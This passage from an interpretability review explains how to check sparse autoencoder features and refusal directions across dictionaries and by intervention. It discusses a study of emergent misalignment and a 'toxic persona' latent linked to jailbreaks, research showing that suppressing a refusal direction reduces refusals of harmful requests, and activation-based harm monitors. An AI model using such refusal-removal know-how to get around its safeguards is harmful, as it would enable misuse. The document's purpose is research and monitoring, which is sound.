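Failure to replicate on another model is harder to interpret than failure on new prompts. The working group advised testing a similar population first because a genetic variant can be associated with a disease in one population but not in another. It gave the example of the diabetes gene TCF7L2, where the associations of particular variants differed between West Africa and East Asia. Likewise, a refusal latent can be real in one model but have no counterpart in a model trained to refuse differently.

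### Matching latents across dictionaries

To check whether a candidate reappears in another SAE, the researcher has to find its counterpart. Matching latents by number doesn't work, because their order in a dictionary is arbitrary. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, which equals the dot product $d_i \cdot d'_j$ when both directions have length 1.

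The simplest method matches each latent to the most similar latent in the other SAE, so several latents can share a counterpart. One-to-one matching gives each latent a different counterpart and chooses the pairs to maximize their average similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can do efficiently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the two methods pick the same counterpart for the vast majority of latents.

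Many studies count a pair as a match if the cosine is at least 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, but the two directions are still about 45 degrees apart, and only half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

Two latents can also point the same way but fire on different tokens. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* therefore compares what the two latents actually add to a vision model's activations. The squared difference, as a share of the first latent's squared contribution, is

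$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the two latents' activations across all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. With $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, the difference is 0.29, which exceeds the paper's limit of 0.25 even though the directions agree closely. The paper also ablated each latent and its match separately. The two ablations had nearly the same effect on the model's output for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

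Another option is to correlate the two latents' activations over many texts. This also works between models, where decoder directions are not comparable because each model has its own activation space. The texts should be varied, since two latents can correlate highly on a narrow set of texts just because their concepts always occur together there.

Feature splitting makes matching harder when the two dictionaries differ in size. A small SAE might have one latent for base64 (a way of encoding data as characters), while a larger one has separate latents for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes text. One-to-one matching can pair the original latent with only one of the three, so the other two appear to be new.

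Latents can also combine. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small SAE with latents for "blue" and "square" and a larger one with a latent for blue squares. If the "blue" and "square" directions are at right angles and contribute equally, the combined direction has a cosine of 0.707 with each, just high enough to count as a match. With three such directions, the cosine falls to 0.58, which is too low. Leask and colleagues found that a latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

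Leask and colleagues grouped latents by linking those whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold, then swapped whole groups between SAEs. They also found latents in larger SAEs that resembled none in the smaller ones. Adding these latents to a smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionaries had missed some information.

Suppose a small dictionary has a general refusal latent and a larger one splits it into latents for refusals about weapons, medicine and privacy. Each narrower latent fires on fewer texts and may miss the cutoff, so the screen would seem not to replicate. Before concluding that it failed, the researcher should check whether several latents in the larger dictionary together reproduce the original latent's activations.

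### How often dictionaries agree

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, while two with about 33,000 latents for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, on average about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

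Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Agreement was higher than in Llama, which is not surprising because these dictionaries were smaller and the researchers compared only decoder directions. Training on more text reduced the share of unstable latents, which leveled off at about 8%.

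The type of SAE also affects how consistent its latents are, though researchers disagree about which type is better. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active on each token instead of using a penalty. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report an average cosine of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK SAEs and argue that these SAEs are more consistent than standard ones. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, 76% to 81% of latents in standard SAEs were stable, although those SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Differences in how many latents never fire may explain part of the disagreement.

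High agreement can also come from how researchers set up the comparison. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) showed that "archetypal" SAEs had seemed unusually stable because every run started from the same decoder directions. When they used random directions instead, archetypal SAEs agreed less across runs than ordinary TopK SAEs did. They also showed that cosines are too high if researchers don't first subtract the average activation. For one set of directions from Pythia-160M, the average cosine was 0.36 without this step and 0.002 with it.

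The same problem may affect *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which retrained SAEs on a vision-language model with a different seed. It reports that 84% of latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the same-numbered latent in the other run. Because the order of latents is arbitrary, independent runs would almost never number them the same way. Both runs must therefore have started from nearly the same dictionary. The result shows that further training from that dictionary is repeatable, but not that independently trained SAEs would agree.

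### Artifacts or many valid dictionaries

If a candidate has no counterpart in a second SAE, it may be an artifact of training the first. Gerasimov and colleagues found some support for this. Their unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing unstable latents also made little difference to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Checking stability also revealed a problem that labels did not. In SAEs trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, although the remaining latents could still get high interpretability scores.

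But many unshared latents seem meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found one that fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activations well. Its closest match in the other SAE was almost unrelated. If each SAE can represent only some of a model's concepts, two SAEs can learn different ones without either being wrong.

Two SAEs can also describe the same information in different ways. Any two directions in a plane that aren't parallel can serve as its axes, so if a model spreads several concepts over a plane, each SAE may learn different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions changed. They then built artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly,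 but latents for those 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that concepts sharing a plane can produce unstable latents, but not that this accounts for every unstable latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity for concepts that vary continuously. An SAE can represent the whole range with a small group of latents or use a separate latent for each part of it.

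Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there may be one true dictionary. They prove that if activations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions, then under certain conditions larger SAEs recover more of that set, starting with the most common directions. SAEs would then differ mainly in the rare directions. To test this, they trained SAEs of many sizes on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

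These results make it hard to dismiss SAE latents in general as artifacts, but they don't settle whether a unique dictionary exists. A model could have some directions that every SAE finds and others that can be described equally well in many ways. The evidence on frequency is more consistent, since both Peng and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues found that common latents are more likely to reappear. This suggests that a latent for refusal, which is common in chat data, is more likely to reappear than one for an unusual form of deception.

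A researcher can run the discovery and confirmation texts through several independently trained SAEs. If each one has a latent that fires on the same texts and separates the two classes about equally well, the finding doesn't depend on the training seed. If the best latents differ but lie in the same small region of activation space, the researcher can report that region but should not treat any single latent as the model's own unit. If only one SAE has a suitable latent, that latent could be an artifact or represent a rare concept that the others missed. A probe trained directly on the activations can help here because it doesn't depend on any dictionary.

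## Testing whether a feature affects behavior

A latent that replicates on new texts and in other dictionaries is still only known to be associated with the behavior. To find out whether it affects the behavior, a researcher has to change the latent while the model runs and see how the output changes. Guo and colleagues, who found the mismatch in the "Turkish" example, also worked out mathematically why a contrast can't replace this test.

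### Why association does not determine effect

Suppose activations have only two entries, $x$ and $y$, and a researcher has two prompts. The first has activations $(0, 0)$ and output 0, and the second has activations $(1, 0)$ and output 1. The model might compute $x$, $x + 5y$ or $x - 5y$, since all three fit both prompts. If the researcher steers by adding 1 to $y$, the output stays the same, rises by 5 or falls by 5, depending on which function the model computes. The researcher can't tell which from these prompts, because $y$ is 0 in both.

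Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let $F(h)$ be the model's output as a function of its activations $h$, and let $V$ be the set of all directions that can be built from differences between the activations of natural prompts. Take any vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and any observed activation $h_1$, and define

$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h_1)$$

On every natural prompt, $h - h_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and $F_\zeta$ gives the same outputs as $F$. Every correlation, rank test, difference of means and probe is therefore the same for both. But if an intervention changes the activations by $\bar u$ on average, its effects on $F_\zeta$ and $F$ differ by $\bar u \cdot \zeta$. Unless $\bar u$ lies in $V$, choosing $\zeta$ can make this difference any real number.

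In their data, over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. That figure comes from groups of at most eleven prompts with the same task, answer and length, so it overstates the problem for a screen with hundreds of varied prompts. Even so, activations from 1,000 prompts, each read at one token, can vary in at most 999 directions, while the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model typically have about 4,000 dimensions.

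### Three sources of error

More varied prompts would eventually cover every direction, but a probe could still mispredict the effect of an intervention. A linear probe fits a slope to the relation between a latent's score and the output. Multiplying the slope by the average change an intervention makes to that score gives a predicted effect, $\rho$. The intervention's actual first-order effect is

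$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)]$$

where $\Delta(h)$ is the change to the activations and the gradient $\nabla F(h)$ is how fast the output responds to a small change in each entry. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between the two is exactly

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

Each term has a small example in which the other two are zero.

| Term | Activations | Output | Edit | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ |
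|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $c$, omitted variable | two entries that are always equal | the second entry | add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| $e$, uneven edits | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to zero | −0.5 | −1 |

The curvature term, which the paper calls a Stein residual, arises because a probe fits a straight line between prompts. For example, the line through the points on $x^3$ at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

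The omitted-variable term is another case of confounding. If a weapons latent always fires together with a refusal latent, a probe on the weapons latent captures the effects of both, but an intervention on the weapons latent changes only that latent. The same mismatch occurs when the probe uses the last token and the intervention changes other tokens.

The last term matters for ablation, which changes the activations most on prompts where the latent is most active. If the model is also unusually sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity gives the wrong answer. The term is zero for steering, which adds the same vector everywhere.

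The third example also shows a limit of $\alpha$. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and does nothing on the rest, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe's estimate is correct by luck, and the gradient's is wrong because the slope flattens as the activation approaches zero. A first-order effect describes small edits, and complete ablation may be too large an edit for it to describe accurately.

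A difference of means has the same problems as a probe, because for a two-class label it equals the probe's slope up to a rescaling.

### How large the errors are in practice

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals, completing antonyms and adding numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

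For latents chosen by a statistical importance score, the median first-order effect was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient, so the coefficient overstated the effect by a factor of roughly 20 to 35. For latents chosen because their coefficients were large, the coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step. The researchers re-estimated the coefficients on separate prompts, so the winner's curse doesn't explain these gaps.

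The inflated scores also ranked the latents incorrectly, which makes them unreliable even as a screen. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the top-ranked latent by gradient was the one with the largest response to a small steering step. The same was true of the importance score in four combinations and the probe coefficient in two, compared with about three expected from picking at random.

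They also ablated latents one at a time. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe's figure looks worse than guessing because the probe used only the last token, where many latents never fire. For those latents it predicted no change, which counted as an error. Probes that averaged over tokens mostly avoided this problem, but their signs still differed from the gradient's for 16% to 54% of latents.

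In the "Turkish" example, the gradient predicted both results well. In units of the task's standard deviation, the predicted change for the top-ranked latent was 0.012 and the measured change was 0.015. For the latent ranked 23rd, the predicted change was 0.224 and the measured change was 0.201.

Features that respond to a contrast can also affect behavior in the expected direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited images by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or pedestrian, and selected the SAE features that responded most. Amplifying the features that became more active after such an edit tended to make the system brake harder. It probably helped that each edit changed only one object in the scene.

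### Computing the gradient score

The gradient score, also known as attribution patching, takes little computing power. For an ablation it works as follows.

1. Choose a single number $F$ that reflects the behavior, such as the log-probability of a refusal's opening words minus that of a compliant opening.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record the activation $z_{tj}$ of each latent $j$ at each token $t$.
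3. Run one backward pass, the same operation that training uses, to get the gradient $g_t$ of $F$ with respect to the activations at the SAE's layer.
4. For each latent, compute

$$-\sum_t z_{tj}\,(d_j \cdot g_t)$$

5. Average over prompts.

The dot product $d_j \cdot g_t$ measures how sensitive the model is to the latent's decoder direction, and $-z_{tj}$ is how far the ablation moves the activations along that direction. For steering, the size of the added vector replaces $-z_{tj}$. The backward pass is the same for every latent, so one pass per prompt is enough to score the whole dictionary. Each analysis took Guo and colleagues at most about two GPU-hours per model.

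They then tested whether the score is a better way to choose latents. They used several rules to pick sets of up to ten latents on some of the prompts, then ablated each set on the remaining prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the difference of class means, the rule closest to an ordinary dataset contrast, in 24 of the 28, but had no average advantage over them on Gemma-2-2B. The comparison somewhat favors the gradient, because that rule picked latents whose effects add up, while the others could mix latents that raise the answer's probability with latents that lower it.

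Large edits make the score unreliable. When Guo and colleagues steered by a latent's maximum activation, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the latents chosen by importance score. When they steered by five times as much, the prediction was off by more than half its size for 65% to 74% of them, and the gradient identified the most effective latent in only 5 of the 28 combinations.

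Saturation causes a related failure. Suppose the probability of refusing is $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and several features together give $z = 6$, so the model refuses 99.8% of the time and the curve is almost flat. For a feature that contributes 8 to $z$, the gradient predicts that ablation lowers the probability by 0.02, to 0.98, but it actually falls to 0.12. A low score would therefore lead us to discard a feature that the refusal depends on. Averaging the gradient at several points between the original and edited activations reduces this error. It is simpler to use the score only to make a shortlist and then run the real interventions.

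The score also requires a differentiable output. Refusals often begin with one of a few stock phrases, whose log-probability can serve as that output, but no single log-probability measures whether a long answer is deceptive.

### A two-stage screen for misaligned personas

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers steered with each candidate feature directly instead of using gradients. The study is a good template for a two-stage screen that uses a contrast to narrow the list of candidates and interventions to choose among those that remain.

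They fine-tuned nine copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each. Eight copies were trained on obviously bad advice, each in a different domain, such as health or car maintenance, and the ninth was trained on insecure code. All nine became broadly misaligned. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and passed the activations through an SAE with 2.1 million latents. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen after fine-tuning, averaged over the nine models, and kept the top 1,000.

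In the second stage, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of the activation vector at that layer. A grader model scored the answers for malicious intent. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each latent, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. This left ten latents.

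The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text, it fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that assign the model a persona. Steering the original model toward this latent made it answer like a comic-book villain. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced their misalignment.

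The contrast alone would not have picked out these latents. The toxic persona latent ranked 10th by its rise in activation, and the other nine ranked 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. A researcher who kept only the top 30 would have missed nine of the ten. The first stage should therefore keep many latents when it is practical to test them in the second stage.

Other results also link the toxic persona latent to misalignment. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The aligned models included some fine-tuned on correct advice in the same domains, so the latent doesn't merely respond to the subject matter. Adding its direction to the original model made the bad-advice training data more predictable, which explains why training on that data would strengthen the latent. Its activation also rose when only 5% of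 the training data was bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

The effect sizes are probably too high, because the researchers used the same 44 prompts to rank the latents, tune the strengths and measure the result. The steering was also strong. If the 64 latents active on a token contributed equally and at right angles, each would account for about 0.125 of the vector's length, a third of the strength used in the first sweep. The researchers describe the case as relatively easy. They already knew the bad behavior, a grader could spot it, and fine-tuning had been brief. When they ranked latents on the training data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent still ranked 58th, but two of the ten latents fell out of the top 1,000.

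A second stage is useful only if it can reject candidates. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected 300 latents by contrast for each combination of model and SAE, then discarded those with too little effect on the output. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all 300 passed. The paper attributes this to a larger dictionary with more directions relevant to refusal, but the threshold may have been too low. Putting 300 random latents through the same filter would help show whether it was.

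### Controls for an intervention

A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will alter its output, so an effect means little without a comparison. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested latents that supposedly make a model reveal personal information. They fine-tuned three models on synthetic medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. At each of three layers in each model, they chose one latent for each of the four types of information: the one whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the correct information. They then tested the chosen latents on separate examples.

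Seventeen of the 36 latents met the usual standard, a sufficient drop in the log-probability of the correct information. The team then also required the correct information to fall in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and both effects to be at least five times those of a random direction of the same size. Only one latent met this stricter standard, and three did when the team lowered the requirement from five times to twice.

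**Matched random latents.** A random direction drawn uniformly from the whole space may be a weak baseline, because it is nearly at right angles to everything the model represents and so may have unusually little effect. In one case from Llama, the chosen latent did better than these uniform random directions but worse than 14 of 20 random decoder directions from the same SAE. The one latent that passed every test had a larger effect than any of the 20.

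Matching control latents on how often they fire is also useful. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 latents associated with a model correcting itself while being steered. The rate of self-correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating 26 random latents with similar firing rates and strengths raised it slightly, to 4.2%. This suggests that the effect is specific to the self-correction latents, but the study drew only three random sets. With three sets, the lowest p-value possible under the formula for randomized networks is 0.25.

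**General damage.** An intervention can suppress a behavior by making the model worse at everything. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the latent that passed changed accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks by at most one point, while two that failed lowered it by 12 to 34 points. Comparing with a random direction doesn't replace this check, because intervening on a latent can suppress the behavior more than a random direction does just by damaging the model more. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* strongly suppressed one latent in a Llama model, the diversity of the model's answers to unrelated prompts fell to 27% of normal. A random direction of matched size left it at 90%.

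Steering with 1,000 latents means running 1,000 tests. Even if none of the latents had any effect, the best would beat the unsteered model by about 3.2 standard errors on average by chance. OpenAI's procedure involved about 1,600 combinations of latent and strength. A fair comparison applies the same selection to an equal number of random latents and compares the best from each group.

A latent chosen for its steering effect should be tested on new prompts that also vary the format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of the same length. The average effect was 4.9 standardized units with the original answer labels and zero with the labels reversed. The effect should have stayed the same if the vectors promoted only the behavior, and changed sign if they promoted only a label. The result is consistent with a mixture of the two,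 which the comparison with random vectors could not have revealed without the label reversal.

Strict controls can also reject good features. In a follow-up, Lee and colleagues selected 150 latents by firing rate and measured how much of the memorized information's effect remained after ablating each one, compared with ablating random directions. They counted a latent as indistinguishable from random if the ratio of the remaining effects was between 0.5 and 2, and 146 latents met that criterion. A latent responsible for 40% of the effect would leave a ratio of about 0.6, so it would be counted as indistinguishable too.

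### When ablation has no effect

If ablating a latent changes nothing, the model may not use it, or something else may produce the same effect. In the small network that outputs 1 if either of two copies of the input is 1, switching off one copy leaves the output unchanged, so their effect is visible only when both are switched off. Large dictionaries are prone to this problem because they often split one concept among several latents. A model could keep refusing after a researcher ablates one refusal latent because other refusal latents are still active or because the SAE's reconstruction missed part of the signal.

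Language models also partly compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads (the units within a layer) across ordinary text, though the compensation was incomplete and varied a lot.

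Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation for apparent repair after ablation than backup components that switch on when needed. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Other components already opposed these neurons in the intact model. Weakening the main neurons also weakens this opposition, so the model appears to repair itself.

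To test this, they varied the main neurons' signal gradually, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to the value for the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$). If $r$ is a later component, its contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If a backup component switched on, its contribution would stay flat as $\lambda$ changed and then jump. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at values in between. The team had chosen components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions don't apply to components in general. Other kinds of self-repair may also exist.

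In either case, the drop in behavior after an ablation understates the feature's contribution. Setting a latent to zero also changes it by an arbitrary amount, since zero may be close to its normal value on one prompt and far from it on another. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses leveled off beyond $\lambda = -1$, so a very large intervention doesn't solve the problem. Researchers can learn more by testing several intervention strengths within the natural range and by ablating groups of similar latents together.

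### When steering works through an unused path

Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can produce a behavior through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen even with patching, which uses only natural values because it replaces a feature's value on one prompt with its value on another.

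Suppose one direction, $v_{\text{disc}}$, differs between two prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. Another, $v_{\text{dorm}}$, could change the output but has the same value on both prompts, so it normally plays no part in telling them apart. Now combine them:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}}\right)$$

If the prompts differ by 10 along $v_{\text{disc}}$, they differ by $10/\sqrt{2}$, or about 7.1, along $v$. Patching adds this difference times $v$, which moves the activations by 5 along both $v_{\text{disc}}$ and $v_{\text{dorm}}$. The movement along $v_{\text{disc}}$ has no effect on later layers, but the movement along $v_{\text{dorm}}$ changes the output. The direction $v$ therefore separates the prompts and controls the output, although the model was using neither $v_{\text{disc}}$ nor $v_{\text{dorm}}$ to distinguish the prompts.

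Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 by searching for one that changed the model's answer when patched. The task was to complete sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". The direction appeared to encode the order of the names, but it was in a layer that contributes almost nothing to this task. They argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. SAE latents may also be less prone to it than directions found by searching for an effect, since SAE training doesn't select for effects on behavior. But testing 1,000 latents and keeping the most effective is also a search for an effect.

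Ordinary steering can use a dormant direction even more easily, since the added vector need not match anything the model does on natural text. Showing that the model itself uses a feature requires cases where the behavior occurs without steering. The feature should be active in those cases, and lowering it to its usual level on other texts should reduce the behavior. The toxic persona latent meets the first condition, and negative steering comes close to testing the second. But subtracting a fixed vector can push the activations past their normal level and suppress the behavior through a different mechanism, so resetting the latent to its value in the original model would be a cleaner test.

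## Refusal features

Refusal is one of the easier behaviors to change by intervening on a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues subtracted chat models' mean activations on harmless prompts from their mean activations on harmful ones. Adding the resulting direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them refuse harmful requests less often. The direction therefore affects refusal, but what it represents is less clear, because it came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones rather than refusals with answers.

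### What the usual contrast mixes together

Researchers still use this contrast. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) derives its refusal direction from 450 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection and 450 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. A typical chat model refuses most of the AdvBench prompts and answers nearly all of the Alpaca ones. The sets therefore differ in the harm the request could do, the model's decision to refuse, and the stock phrase it is about to write, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". A feature for any of these would separate the sets, as would a feature for the style of either collection.

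A feature for apologetic wording is of little use for monitoring misuse or reducing needless refusals. Monitoring requires a feature for harm that stays active when someone tricks the model into answering, while reducing needless refusals requires a feature for the decision to refuse.

### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, sorted requests into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. They read the activations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the reply.

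At each token, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the two unusual groups, accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones. Accepted harmful requests should be closer to the refused harmful average if the activations reflect harm, and to the accepted harmless average if they reflect the model's decision.

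| Token | Accepted harmful requests are closer to | Refused harmless requests are closer to |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Just before the reply | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request seem to reflect harm, while those just before the reply seem to reflect the decision whether to refuse. Zhao and colleagues point out that the model may have misjudged how harmful these unusual requests are, in which case the activations at the later token could still reflect its estimate of harm.

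Zhao and colleagues therefore turned to steering, using a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the token before the reply. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone weren't enough to tell the directions apart. After each request, they therefore asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the answer is normally "No". Adding the harmfulness direction generally changed such answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them unchanged.

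This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm, because "No" is also a word used to refuse. In an example from slides by Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The direction more likely promotes negative words than makes the model consider bombs harmless. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of its authors agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal tokens. Swapping the two answer words would help show whether the direction changes the model's judgment or only its wording.

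The slides also give a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. That number is hard to interpret because the directions come from different tokens, and a model may represent the same thing differently at each. Computing both directions at both tokens would allow a fairer comparison.

The separation is useful for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by whether its activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. The harm signal also stayed largely unchanged after fine-tuning that taught the model to accept harmful requests, but it may not survive every attack. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to couple the two directions, reports that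 jailbreaks work by suppressing both before the model begins its reply.

Models may not represent harm as a single feature. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo* reports that the directions for different kinds of harm in Olmo 3 7B share a structured space but do not converge on one direction.

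### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad and colleagues built 11 contrasts from four datasets. Seven concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. The other four concern requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. For each contrast, they computed a difference of means from 32 prompts that warrant refusal and 32 benign ones.

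In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, though the full range was −0.06 to 0.92. The averages of the published values for each type are below.

| Pair of directions | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Both safety | 0.71 |
| Both non-safety | 0.64 |
| One of each | 0.42 |

Sampling noise can't explain the differences. When the team recomputed a direction from another sample of the same category, the average cosine between the two versions was between 0.96 and 0.99. These values are slightly inflated for hate speech and professional advice, which have only 50 prompts each, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14 prompts.

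However, the source of the prompts may explain part of the similarity. Ten of the 11 contrasts take their benign prompts from one dataset, WildGuardMix, and nine of those take their other prompts from elsewhere, so those nine directions all include whatever distinguishes WildGuardMix's benign prompts from other collections. The two remaining contrasts, both about safety, each take both sides from a single dataset. Their directions have an average cosine of only 0.18 with the non-safety directions, compared with 0.51 for the five other safety directions. A batch effect would produce this gap, but the two contrasts also differ from the others in content, so the gap doesn't prove there is one.

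The team then steered with each direction. At the main strength for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of benign ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob for refusal, but any two interventions look alike once the model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength, the model refused 38% to 82% of benign prompts, depending on the direction. The team notes that safety directions take effect at lower strengths and that the curves otherwise have a similar shape. This fits a shared knob, but even the weakest steering they list left harmful refusals at 89% to 97%, so the trade-offs had little room to differ.

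Steering along these directions changed how Gemma refused. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the stated reason in all 25 refusals in one test was the model's own limitations, even though the prompts were harmful. With the direction for incomplete requests, the stated reason in most refusals was that the request was unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where steering along the first direction produced safety refusals more often than any other kind.

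### How the latents were selected

To examine these directions, Joad and colleagues ranked SAE latents by how much more often they fire on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered. They compared only these two groups to exclude cases where the model behaved abnormally. But a crossed design requires the excluded cases, which are harmful prompts that the model answered and benign prompts that it refused. Without them, a latent that fires on 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones scores 0.90 whether or not it is related to refusal.

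Steering with the average direction of the ten highest-ranked latents increased refusals, while steering with random latents had much weaker effects. The selected latents can therefore affect refusal, but they may not represent it, since Zhao and colleagues also got refusals by steering with a harmfulness direction.

The team describes a shared core of latents plus a tail of specialized ones. They took the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each of the 11 contrasts, and between 878 and 893 were on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. The core is probably much smaller. An SAE usually has at most a few hundred latents active on a token, and the team read only one token per prompt, always the same formatting token. Far fewer than 1,000 latents may therefore have had a positive score. The rest of each list would then be latents tied at zero, and a sorting program that breaks ties by latent number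 would put the same ones on every list. The overlap between the top ten latents for each contrast, which the team used for steering, would be better evidence of a shared core.

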